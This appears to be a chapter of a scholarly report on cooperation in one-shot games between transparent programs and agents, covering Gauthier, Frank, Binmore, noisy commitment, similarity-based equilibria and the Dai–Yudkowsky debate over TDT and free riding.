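This is Yudkowsky's rule again, that cooperation pays only if it raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by more than one half. The opponent cooperates with probability cq if the player does and c(1 − q) if it doesn't, a difference of c(2q − 1). The mix of cooperators and defectors among the unresponsive opponents doesn't matter, because defecting against any of them earns one point more than cooperating.

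The payoffs make the requirement this strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to write a Prisoner's Dilemma as a version of Newcomb's Problem. Each player who cooperates gives the other an amount m, and each player who defects collects a smaller amount t. The running example has m = 2 and t = 1. In general, cooperating is better when c(2q − 1) exceeds t/m. With Newcomb's amounts, m = $1,000,000 and t = $1,000, and opponents who are all responsive, predictions need to be right only just over 50.05% of the time.

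Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, reach a similar condition while trying to explain why people often cooperate in anonymous one-shot experiments. They suggest that people carry over a belief from everyday life that others can see what they are up to. Their player intends to cooperate and expects the other player to cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that if it switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect as well. If cooperating has a cost c to the player and gives the other a benefit b, the player should cooperate when αβb is greater than c. In the running example, b is 2 and c is 1, so αβ must exceed one half. A player who is 90% confident that the other will cooperate should therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance of being noticed is above about 56%.

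These are beliefs and can be wrong. Capraro and Halpern stress that their result doesn't depend on what the other player would really do, and how well people read each other is a question for experiments. But cooperation can also survive when beliefs are accurate. If everyone cooperates, β is 1, and nobody gains by switching to defection as long as the real chance of detection is above one half.

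On this model, a 75% chance of detection is more than enough to make cooperation pay when the other player is sure to cooperate otherwise. But a player only breaks even against a predictor that is right 75% of the time, because the predictor also defects against a quarter of the players who were going to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern's opponents never do this. For a player who must treat everyone alike, being misread as a defector weakens the case for cooperating as much as being able to defect unnoticed. A conditional cooperator is better protected, because it can defect against opponents it doesn't trust.

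In Chicken, swerving can pay even when predictions are much less accurate. If the unresponsive drivers all drive on, swerving earns 1 + cq on average and driving on earns 3c(1 − q). Swerving is then better whenever predictions are more accurate than a coin toss, however few drivers respond to them.

### When honest and dishonest players coexist

In Gauthier's condition, the share of conditional cooperators, r, is fixed. Franssen objects that the argument therefore covers only a single rational player who joins a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a policy, r depends on what they choose.

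The objection matters because the inequality can favour either policy at the same error rates, depending on r, the proportion of conditional cooperators. If players recognise 80% of cooperators and accept 20% of defectors, conditional cooperation is better only when r is above one third. If people move towards whichever policy is doing better, the population ends up with only conditional cooperators if r starts above one third, and only defectors if it starts below. A lone conditional cooperator among defectors does worse than they do if it ever accepts one. Gauthier has given each person a reason to cooperate conditionally if enough others already do, which falls short of answering the Fool.

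Real populations contain both honest and dishonest people, and the economist Robert Frank developed a model in which the two types coexist. His *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) starts from the observation that a blush can give away a lie. Blushing is embarrassing at the time, but a person who is known to blush has a great advantage in dealings that require trust. A conscience serves as a commitment, and visible signs of it let others know whom to trust. In Frank's model, the tastes that emerge are those that help people commit themselves.

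According to the website Living Economics, neither type drives out the other. Honest people attract opportunities that are closed to known defectors, which makes up for the occasional loss when a defector fools them. But the gains honest people create also give defectors something to exploit.

For the two types to coexist, the signs of honesty must be informative, but they must also be either imperfect or take some effort to read. Defectors would always earn more if the signs were uninformative, and nobody would ever accept a defector if anyone could read the signs perfectly without effort. Each type must also do better than the other when it becomes too rare. Gauthier's fixed error rates don't meet this requirement, because under them conditional cooperators do better as they become more common. Honest people must instead become easier to fool as their numbers grow.

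Suppose that an honest player can either trust everyone or check for certain whether an opponent is honest, which lowers the player's payoff by 0.1. If a fraction r of players are honest, a player who checks gets 2 from honest opponents and 1 from defectors, minus the 0.1, for an average of 0.9 + r. A player who trusts everyone gets 2 from honest opponents and 0 from defectors, for an average of 2r. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when fewer than 90% of players are honest.

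When the share of honest players, r, is between 10% and 90%, they check and earn more than defectors, who get only 1, so r grows. Above 90%, honest players stop checking, defectors average 1 + 2r, and r falls. The population settles at 90% honest, with five in nine of the honest players checking and both types earning 1.8. If r starts below 10%, honest players still check, but the fee exceeds their gain from cooperating and they die out.

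With a fee of k for checking a player's type, the share of honest players settles at 1 − k, provided that it starts above k. A lower fee means fewer defectors, but some remain as long as the fee is above zero. If the fee is one half or more, honest players can't survive. Coexistence also requires that dishonest players can't easily pass for people who blush, since otherwise even players who check couldn't tell the types apart.

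## What happens when a program can hide what it will do?

In Gauthier's model, conditional cooperators mistake defectors for cooperators at a fixed rate. Defectors have a reason to raise that rate, because if nearly everyone cooperates conditionally, a player that looks like the others and then defects gets 3, while an honest player gets 2.

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to Gauthier on these grounds and calls the mistake the transparent disposition fallacy. Gauthier's argument requires that people can bind themselves to a disposition and that others can see it, and Binmore doubts both. If people benefit from looking trustworthy, they will learn to look trustworthy whether or not they are. Even an honest display may not be enough, since people can drop an intention after others have seen it.

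Some evidence also suggests that people read each other less well than they seem to. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes ran experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma that players could decline to play. People who meant to cooperate did better when they had this option, which looks like skill in choosing partners. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orbell and Dawes concluded that people who expected cooperation based that expectation on their own tendency to cooperate, not on insight into their opponent's character.

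### The cost of a disguise

One reply to Binmore is that mimicry may be expensive or may fail. Suppose that nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, that a disguise costs the mimic k, and that opponents see through it with probability d. The mimic gets 3 when the disguise works and 1 when it fails, so it averages 3 − 2d − k. An honest player gets 2. Mimicry therefore doesn't pay if

2d + k > 1.

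When using a disguise carries no payoff penalty, honesty is the better policy only if the disguise fails more than half the time. A penalty of 0.4 lowers that threshold to 30%.

Losing k to look trustworthy deters mimics only if honest players don't lose it too. If everyone loses k, honest players get 2 − k, and k cancels out of the comparison between them and mimics. Frank's example of blushing meets this condition, because a person who blushes when lying does so without effort, while a liar would have to learn not to blush.

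Programs are in a worse position than people here, because disguising a program may take almost no effort. A programmer can copy a well-known conditional cooperator and add one line that makes it defect in the game that counts. An opponent that reads the whole program will find the line, but one that sees only part of the program, or only some of its past behaviour, may not.

### Acting on a belief about the opponent

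Duclaux and colleagues study this kind of partial view with the model in which each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. They adapt programs written for fully visible opponents to act on beliefs. For every candidate opponent to which the belief gives some weight, the adapted program checks whether the original program would cooperate with that candidate. It adds up the weights of the candidates the original would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level between 0 and 1, which they call its caution.

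For example, a converted DupocBot might receive a belief that assigns 60% probability to another program of its own kind, 25% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It finds the first two acceptable, and their probabilities total 85%. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation when it is converted. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the candidates in its belief, and the real opponent may be the DefectBot to which it assigned a low probability. The proofs also show only what a candidate would do if it were certain it was facing the converted DupocBot. The real opponent is itself uncertain about which program it faces, so it may act differently.

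### Changing the action but not the appearance

A partial view is useless if players can always change what they do without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this condition. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action when it receives that belief.

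They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither picks a program at random, every equilibrium of the program game produces an outcome that was already an equilibrium of the original game, in which the players simply choose actions.

To see why, consider Row's best reply to Column's action in any equilibrium. Some program takes that best reply and looks to Column exactly like the program Row submitted. If Row submitted this look-alike instead, Column's program would receive the same belief and take the same action, so Row would get the payoff of the best reply. But Row cannot gain by switching in an equilibrium, so its original action was already a best reply. The same argument applies to Column, so the two actions form an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, as it does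 when programs are fully visible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Players can still submit programs that cooperate conditionally, but each player would do better by submitting a program that looks the same but defects.

Both players defect even if only one of them can hide what it will do. The part of the proof about Row doesn't depend on what Column can hide, so if only Row has undetectable deviations, Row still defects in every equilibrium. Column then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and it could guarantee 1 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too. Row gets 1, whereas two fully visible players could get 2 each, so Row would be better off if it could give up its ability to hide.

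In Chicken, the theorem also rules out mutual swerving, leaving only the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Undetectable deviations therefore eliminate conditional cooperation in both games, but in Chicken an unconditional defector can still get a payoff of 3 in equilibrium.

Testing a program may not reveal what it will do in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues consider a player who sees only how the opponent's program responds to certain test inputs. The opponent can then change the program's response to any other input without the player noticing. Tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

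At the other extreme, full visibility rules out undetectable deviations because no two programs look the same. Most real signals fall in between and reveal some changes but not others. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that more information doesn't necessarily help, since it also changes the input that programs act on.

### How much do programs need to see?

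Duclaux and colleagues explored the middle ground by giving partial views to the same eight programs that they had tested with full visibility, again with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four decide by simulating the opponent:

- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent would do to CooperateBot.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
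- DBot defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with all others.
- EBot applies the same test as DBot, but also wants some sign that the opponent is willing to cooperate.

Beliefs give the most weight to programs that resemble the real opponent, and the study measures resemblance in two ways. Behavioural signals are based on how many of the eight programs two candidates would treat differently. Syntactic signals are based on how many edits it takes to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the code's length.

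Transparency is the average share of the uncertainty about which of the eight programs the opponent is that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), if all eight are equally likely beforehand. A transparency of 0.48, for example, leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely programs.

The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

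| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible.

Cooperation survives only if the belief about a cooperative program gives enough weight to acceptable candidates and the belief about any program that would exploit it gives them too little. More caution makes the first condition harder to meet. At a caution of 1, a program defects if its belief gives any weight to an unacceptable candidate. Because the beliefs in this study give every program a little weight whenever transparency is incomplete, the most cautious programs can cooperate only with complete transparency.

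Syntactic signals need less transparency than behavioural signals at low caution, but more at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9. Syntactic signals can mislead because programs with very similar code, such as DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot, can act differently. Behavioural signals can also mislead. DupocBot's behaviour is equally close to that of OBot and TitForTatBot, since it differs from each in how it treats two of the eight programs, but TitForTatBot cooperates with DupocBot while OBot defects against it.

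Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations at each level. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, populations kept cycling between programs, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

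When programs are fully visible, DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and its share is always at least one ninth. In 955 of 1,000 simulated populations, it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These two do as well as DupocBot while everyone cooperates, but neither could survive alone, because DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots and OBot can invade one of TitForTatBots.

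The results depend on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues also tried a set of ten programs, including a new one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. DefectBot gets 3 against this program and DupocBot gets 0, so a few populations stayed close to full defection for a very long time. Adding another proof-based conditional cooperator, which the new program cooperates with, brought every population back to full cooperation.

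These other sets were tried only with full visibility, so nobody knows how far they would move the thresholds in the table. The thresholds also depend on an assumption about whether programs can prove that another program's search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

A more serious limitation is that players must choose from the eight programs, and all the programs in a given game share the same caution, so nobody can write a new program to exploit the signal in use. With syntactic signals, the obvious way to do this would be to take a long conditional cooperator and make one small change that causes it to defect. The thresholds show how much programs need to see when opponents are imperfectly visible, but not when opponents are designed to hide what they will do.

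### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

Players may be able to cooperate even if all they see is a single number. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which each player submits a policy, and each policy then receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. A simple policy cooperates if the measured difference is at or below some threshold and defects otherwise.

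In their main example, the difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds, plus a random amount between 0 and 1 that each player draws separately. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first player cooperates if its random amount is at most 1/4, and the second if its own is at most 1/2. They therefore cooperate 25% and 50% of the time.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds it and they always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by a small amount x, the measured difference grows by x, and the other player's probability of cooperating falls by x. The first player's own probability of cooperating falls by 2x, because the measured difference is larger and its threshold is lower. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player loses two points when the other stops cooperating and gains one point when it stops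 cooperating itself. The player who lowered its threshold therefore loses 2x and gains 2x on average, so it breaks even.

Mutual cooperation is thus barely an equilibrium with these payoffs. If one player lowers its threshold to 1/2, it never cooperates, while the other still cooperates half the time. The defector still averages 2, but the other player's average drops from 2 to 0.5. If the payoff were 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting alone, the defector's average would drop from 3 to 2.5.

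The shape of the noise matters more than its amount. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the noise doubles, players can double their thresholds and cooperate as before. If the noise can be arbitrarily large, a player always cooperates only if its policy is to cooperate whatever it observes, and defectors can exploit that policy. With this report's standard payoffs and normally distributed noise, each player cooperates at most half the time in equilibrium, for an average payoff of 1.5.

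With the right measure of how much two policies differ, players can sustain any outcome that they could sustain with fully visible programs, including very unequal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues find such outcomes odd, since policies that act differently towards each other are hardly similar. They prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them alike, is lowest for exact copies and gives a player little information when it is high. The proof covers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma used in this report qualifies. Chicken doesn't, because driving on instead of swerving gains a player a point if the other driver swerves and loses a point if the other driver doesn't.

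Players may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks take turns improving their policies against each other in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Networks that started from random policies generally ended up defecting. Cooperating with similar opponents benefits a network only if its opponent does the same, so neither network gained by doing it first. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was about −2.8.

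*Similarity* can also mean the extent to which other players' choices follow one's own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses this meaning in a game where n players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot, which grows by a factor M before everyone shares it equally. If b measures how strongly the others' choices follow the player's own, contributing pays when

b > (n − M)/(M(n − 1)).

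With two players and M = 4/3, a contributor loses half as much as the other player gains, as a cooperator does in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarity must then exceed one half, which is the same as Yudkowsky's condition. With ten players and the same M, it must exceed 0.72, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its own contribution.

In both models, the players can trust the measure of similarity. A policy that resembled a conditional cooperator in everything but its action would make the measure misleading. Oesterheld and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the measure reflects how the two policies make the decision at hand. They also show that if the measure never varies, the only equilibria are those of the original game.

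### Does slight noise destroy the value of commitment?

Economists had already found that commitments can be sensitive to noise. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied games in which one player moves first and another sees that move almost perfectly. He concluded that even slight noise in what the second player sees removes the advantage of moving first.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which one can read as a contest between two firms. The leading firm can choose a high or a moderate output, and its rival can then hold back or compete. The leader's payoff comes first:

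| | Rival holds back | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Moderate output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Moderate output is better for the leader whatever the rival does. So if the firms choose at the same time, the leader picks moderate output, the rival competes, and each gets 4. But if the rival can see the leader's choice, the leader does better by committing to high output, because the rival then holds back and the leader gets 5.

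Now suppose the rival misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred. If the rival is certain that the leader has chosen high output, it will treat any sign of moderate output as a misreading and hold back anyway, even though its readings are almost always right. The leader can then switch to moderate output and get 6. High output therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium in which both firms' choices are certain. The only such equilibrium gives each firm 4.

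The same thing happens to a commitment to cooperate conditionally. Suppose Hume's second farmer can commit either to imitating the first farmer or to refusing help regardless, and the first farmer sees an almost perfect sign of which the second chose. If the first farmer is sure the second is an imitator, he will ignore a sign to the contrary and help. The second farmer then does better by committing to refuse, so the two end up where they would be without a commitment.

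Noise does less damage in Chicken. The first driver driving on and the second swerving is an equilibrium even without commitment, so it remains one when the second driver's view is poor. But the first driver can no longer count on this outcome, because a second driver who is sure the first will swerve may drive on regardless of what he sees.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. His game also has an equilibrium in which the leader nearly always commits, and its outcome approaches the outcome of a perfectly visible commitment as the noise disappears.

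In the example of Hume's farmers, suppose the sign is wrong 1% of the time, and the second farmer commits to imitation 99% of the time and to refusal otherwise. A bad sign is then equally likely to be a misreading or a real refusal, so after one the first farmer expects 1 whether he helps or not. He therefore loses nothing by helping after about 49% of bad signs, as well as after every good one. If he does, the second farmer averages 1.995 whether he commits to imitation or to refusal, so he has no reason to change his mixture. That average is almost the full 2 that a perfectly visible commitment would earn.

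The occasional refusals give the first farmer a reason to pay attention to the sign, much as a dishonest minority in the model with a fee kept honest players checking. This equilibrium exists as long as the sign is wrong less than a third of the time. Gauthier's condition gives the same limit when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator and both kinds of error are equally common. In Bagwell's example, Turocy finds that the leader can keep most of its advantage if the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

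The equilibrium without commitment also exists, so the dispute is about which equilibrium to expect. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* supports the mixed equilibrium with a general theory of how players select among equilibria. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the result to more players. When observation is slightly noisy, every game without special coincidences among its payoffs has an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that perfect observation would allow.

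In the laboratory, people's behaviour came closer to the mixed equilibrium than to Bagwell's prediction. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. In the last round, 19 of 20 leaders committed when the signal was wrong 1% of the time, and 14 of 20 did when it was wrong 10% of the time. Without noise, 14 of 20 also committed, which the experimenters attributed mainly to boredom. The students weren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a leader in this game commits in order to gain while the follower loses, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would trust a promise to cooperate.

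The effort of observing the leader, as well as noise, can undermine commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if observing the leader takes even a small effort, both players get the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe anything. This is because a follower who is already sure what he would see won't make the effort to look. Commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational and sometimes make mistakes. It can also regain its value if the follower chooses how much effort to put into getting a more precise signal. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that contests with this feature have a mixed equilibrium in which the first mover keeps the whole benefit of committing.

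## Who gains when players cannot tell which opponent they face?

Sometimes players don't have even a noisy signal of which policy their opponent follows. They may still know which policies are in use and how common each one is.

In August 2009, Wei Dai described a game of this kind as an objection to TDT. A host has built two programs that run TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. One tries to produce as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples, so neither has any stake in the other's success. An outsider who knows how both programs work then submits a third. The TDT programs receive the outsider's source code, and the host picks two of the three programs at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither learns which opponent it faces. Dai's payoffs are 6 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

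Suppose the outsider submits a program that always defects. If the host picks a TDT program, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT program or the defector. The two TDT programs run the same computation, so they make the same choice. If both cooperate, each gets 5 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2.5. If both defect, each gets 1. They therefore cooperate, even though they have read the outsider's code and can predict that it will defect. The defector gets 6 whenever it plays.

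If the outsider submits a third TDT program instead, all three cooperate and get 5. Submitting a defector earns the outsider one point more and halves what the TDT programs earn. Causal decision theory and TDT both recommend submitting the defector, since the TDT programs read the submission.

Dai concluded that TDT isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that someone who follows it may want to replace it with another theory. If a TDT player had to take the outsider's place and could rewrite itself before the others read its code, it would apparently turn itself into a defector. Yudkowsky replied that rewriting adds nothing, because any reason to become a defector is already a reason to defect. Dai answered that rewriting makes the player indistinguishable from one that was a defector all along. Another participant doubted that this disguise would last, because if many players adopted it,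 others would start to suspect every defector of being a TDT player in disguise.

### How many fellow cooperators are enough?

The same calculation works for any mixture of opponents. Let s be the share of possible opponents that run TDT, and suppose that the rest always defect. A TDT program averages sR + (1 − s)S if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets P from everyone, because the other TDT programs defect too. Cooperating is better when

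s > (P − S)/(R − S).

With Dai's payoffs, the threshold is one fifth. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is one half, which is also the threshold for a player whom responsive opponents predict perfectly. The two TDT programs in the three-player game would therefore only break even with these payoffs.

T, the payoff for defecting alone, does not appear in the condition, because a TDT program cannot expect to get it. Raising T from 6 to 100 would greatly increase the defector's payoff without changing when the TDT programs cooperate. Lowering S, the payoff for cooperating alone, from 0 to −5 would raise the threshold from 20% to 60%.

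In a large population with Dai's payoffs, TDT programs average 5s while they cooperate, and defectors average 6s + (1 − s), or 1 + 5s:

| Share of TDT programs (s) | TDT programs average | Defectors average |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Below 1/5 | 1 | 1 |

Defectors earn exactly one point more than TDT programs whenever more than a fifth of the population runs TDT. If the more successful policy spreads, defectors become more common until TDT's share falls to one fifth. TDT programs then stop cooperating, and everyone gets 1 point. Defectors stop spreading because neither policy has an advantage, but they now earn far less than the 6 points the first defectors earned.

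Gauthier's inequality also favours defection here, because players who accept everyone do no better than guessing. But Gauthier compares two policies for one player while holding everyone else's policy fixed. A TDT program compares its payoff if all the TDT programs cooperate with its payoff if they all defect. Both comparisons are correct, so the TDT programs can be right to cooperate while the outsider is right to submit a defector.

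Chicken has no such threshold. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, TDT drivers average 1 + s if they all swerve and 0 if they all drive on, so they swerve however few of them there are. Defectors average 3s, which is more than 1 + s only when s is above one half. If the more successful policy spreads, the population settles at half swervers and half defectors, each averaging 1.5. Free riding, or profiting from others' cooperation without cooperating, is therefore limited in Chicken even though cooperation never collapses.

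### Could the cooperators defect in response?

Yudkowsky pointed out that the outsider is relying on the TDT programs to cooperate even when the outsider submits a defector. The TDT programs could instead defect in that case. The outsider would then do better to submit a TDT program, for a payoff of 5, than a defector, for a payoff of 1.

Once a defector has arrived, the TDT programs get 1 if they carry out the threat and 2.5 if they tolerate the defector, so a threat that fails leaves them worse off. Suppose that every outsider submits a defector to programs that tolerate one, and that the threat deters each outsider with probability e. Programs that make the threat then average 5e + (1 − e), or 1 + 4e. This is more than 2.5 if e is above three eighths, so the threat is worth making if it would deter more than that share of outsiders.

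It cannot deter an outsider who never considered how the TDT programs would respond. Yudkowsky compared such a player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. He argued that the cardboard may sometimes come out ahead, but that this doesn't make it more rational than its opponents. He added that Dai's outsider differs from the cardboard because the outsider picks a defector after working out what the TDT programs will do. Whether the TDT programs can account for that reasoning depends on who moves logically first, which both men regarded as an open problem.

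In a large population, TDT programs could set a minimum share of cooperators and all defect if the share falls below it. Yudkowsky suggested this as a way to deter any sizeable group from defecting, though he was very unsure it would work. Suppose the minimum is 90% and everyone else cooperates. Each member of a group that makes up 15% of the population then gets 5 if the group cooperates and 1 if it defects. But a single defector among a thousand players barely changes the share and still gets almost 6, so the minimum deters only groups large enough to push the share below it.

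Enforcing the minimum would also mostly hurt other cooperators. If 85% of players were still willing to cooperate, each of them could average 4.25 by ignoring the defectors but would get 1 by enforcing the rule. A higher minimum would deter smaller groups of defectors, but a few defectors who had never heard of the rule could then end cooperation for everyone. Dai still thought the minimum might have to be close to 100% if defectors can use their winnings to multiply or gather resources, because a single defector could start a chain reaction.

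### Can everyone be the exception?

Yudkowsky also asked how the two TDT programs came to exist if submitting a defector is always the sensible choice. In Dai's game, the host provides them. If three designers each had to submit a program and all reasoned alike, they would all submit defectors and get 1, or all submit TDT programs and get 5. A designer who gains by being the exception needs reasons that the others don't share.

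How unusual those reasons must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose a share g of all designers reason alike and make the same choice, while the rest submit TDT programs. If the group submits defectors, each averages 6(1 − g) + g, or 6 − 5g, as long as enough TDT programs remain to keep cooperating. If the group submits TDT programs, each gets 5. Defecting is therefore better only if g is below one fifth. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting is better for any group smaller than half the population.

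Yudkowsky accepted that a small group might do better by defecting while a large one cooperates, but he doubted that many groups could exploit this. If ten groups each contain a tenth of the designers, each group works out that defecting would earn it 5.5 instead of 5, so all ten defect and get 1. Because they all had the same reason to defect, they were really one large group. Designers also can't escape from a large group by basing their choice on something random, since others in the group would think of the same trick.

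Dai replied that people do not all reason alike. Someone is bound to find defection obvious and resist every argument against it. That person can pretend to agree with the others, submit a defector and do better than all of them. Dai asked why we shouldn't call this the smart choice if smart players are the ones who win. Yudkowsky's argument gives designers a reason to cooperate if enough others think as they do, but it gives little reason to someone who has good evidence of thinking differently.

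An updateless program can't gain from a label that makes it unusual if it chooses its policy before learning the label. One commenter imagined a population of such programs, 99% of them in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. If every program followed the policy of defecting only in red rooms, then with Dai's payoffs those in red rooms would average 5.95 and those in blue rooms 4.95, for an overall average of about 4.96. Cooperating in every room earns 5, so the programs ignore the colours. They could exploit the label only if they knew it from the start and never had to choose a policy without it.

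### Is this a fault in the decision theory?

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) lists Dai's game first among open problems in decision theory, under the name "2TDT-1CDT". Vladimir Nesov replied that the earlier discussion had already resolved it. Thirteen years later, Dai answered that it was still open and offered a version without an outsider. In a population of TDT agents, a random mutation turns one into a causal decision theorist. Everyone knows this has happened, but not to whom. When two of them meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the TDT agents still cooperate and the mutant defects. The mutant now has good reason not to become a TDT agent again or let one act on its behalf.

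One argument for TDT and UDT is that other agents would want to become more like those who follow them, as a causal decision theorist would before facing Newcomb's Problem. But the mutant doesn't want this, and Dai worried that people might be in the mutant's position. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists the game among several problems that left Dai unsure whether UDT is even on the right track.

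Some commenters didn't think the game counts against UDT. One argued that the mutant benefits only because others overestimate how closely its choice follows theirs, much as anyone benefits from being able to cheat unnoticed. Dai replied that nobody in the game is mistaken, since everyone knows there is one mutant and assigns the right probability to meeting it. That seems correct, but the mutant's advantage still comes from being rare and unrecognisable, so it isn't a sign of better reasoning.

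Another suggestion was that the game favours small groups, whatever theory they follow. If two groups each maximise their own members' average payoff, the larger one cooperates and the smaller one defects. Dai objected that TDT agents gain no advantage from being the minority. A lone TDT agent among causal decision theorists gets a payoff of 1 like everyone else, because causal decision theorists defect even when they are the majority. A small group therefore benefits only if the large group is willing to cooperate.

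Vanessa Kosoy analyzed the problem using a theory of learning agents that haggle. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get, then lowers its demand until it belongs to a group that can guarantee all its members what they demand. In the three-player game, identical agents eventually cooperate. If one agent lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, they may settle on cooperating while it defects. A causal decision theorist could therefore switch to haggling slowly and be no worse off. However, all three may end up defecting if they haggle at very different speeds. Kosoy described the theory as unfinished, and it does not specify how quickly an agent should lower its demands.

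### When one action must serve two opponents

Defectors can also free ride on players who recognise them perfectly. In 2011, the blogger orthonormal described a game in which a host picks three agents at random from a population and shows each the others' source code. Each agent then privately cooperates or defects. An agent that defects gets two children, which are near-copies of itself. An agent that cooperates gets none from its own choice, but gives three children to each of the other two. The agents care only about how many children they have, and they leave the population after playing.

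An agent must either cooperate with both of its opponents or defect against both. When a TDT agent meets another TDT agent and a defector, it gets three children if both TDT agents cooperate and two if both defect, so they cooperate. The defector then gets three children from each of them as well as its own two. A TDT agent that meets two defectors has nobody to cooperate with, so it defects.

| Agents in the game | Children per TDT agent | Children per defector |
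|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents and one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent and two defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | – | 2 |

If a share r of the population runs TDT, a TDT agent has 6r + 2(1 − r)² children on average and a defector has 2 + 6r². TDT agents do better when r is below one half and defectors do better when it is above, so the population settles at half of each, with an average of 3.5 children instead of the 6 that TDT agents would have in a population without defectors. If defecting instead brings 200 children and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others, the population settles at a hundred defectors for every TDT agent.

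CliqueBots, which here cooperate only if both of the other agents are exact copies, eventually take over any population that also contains TDT agents and defectors. They exploit pairs of TDT agents just as defectors do, but get six children each when three of them meet. They also defect when two of them meet a defector, so all three agents get two children. If the CliqueBots had cooperated, they would have had three each and the defector eight, so defecting leaves each CliqueBot with one child fewer and the defector with six fewer.

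Commenters quickly objected that the TDT agents had achieved their goal. They wanted as many children as possible, not a large share of the population, and three children are better than two. Orthonormal gave the same answer a few days later in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011). If TDT agents care about their distant descendants, they will cooperate only when both of the other agents also run TDT. They then crowd out the defectors and have at least a fair chance against CliqueBots. In a more varied population they can do better than CliqueBots, which refuse to cooperate with any other kind of agent. But this strategy works only if the game lasts long enough and the agents give enough weight to later generations.

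This reply is convincing for orthonormal's game but less so for Dai's. It shows that the TDT programs are right to prefer 2.5 to 1, even if the defector gets more. However, the outsider wants only a high payoff, and still gets a higher one by submitting a defector.

Caring about distant descendants also helps less when nobody can recognise defectors. Orthonormal's agents can defect in games that include a defector and cooperate in the rest, but TDT agents in an anonymous population can only cooperate with everyone or defect against everyone. If payoffs are numbers of children, defecting against everyone stops the defectors' share from growing, because both kinds of agent then have one child each. But it doesn't reduce that share, and the TDT agents lose all the gains from cooperating with each other.

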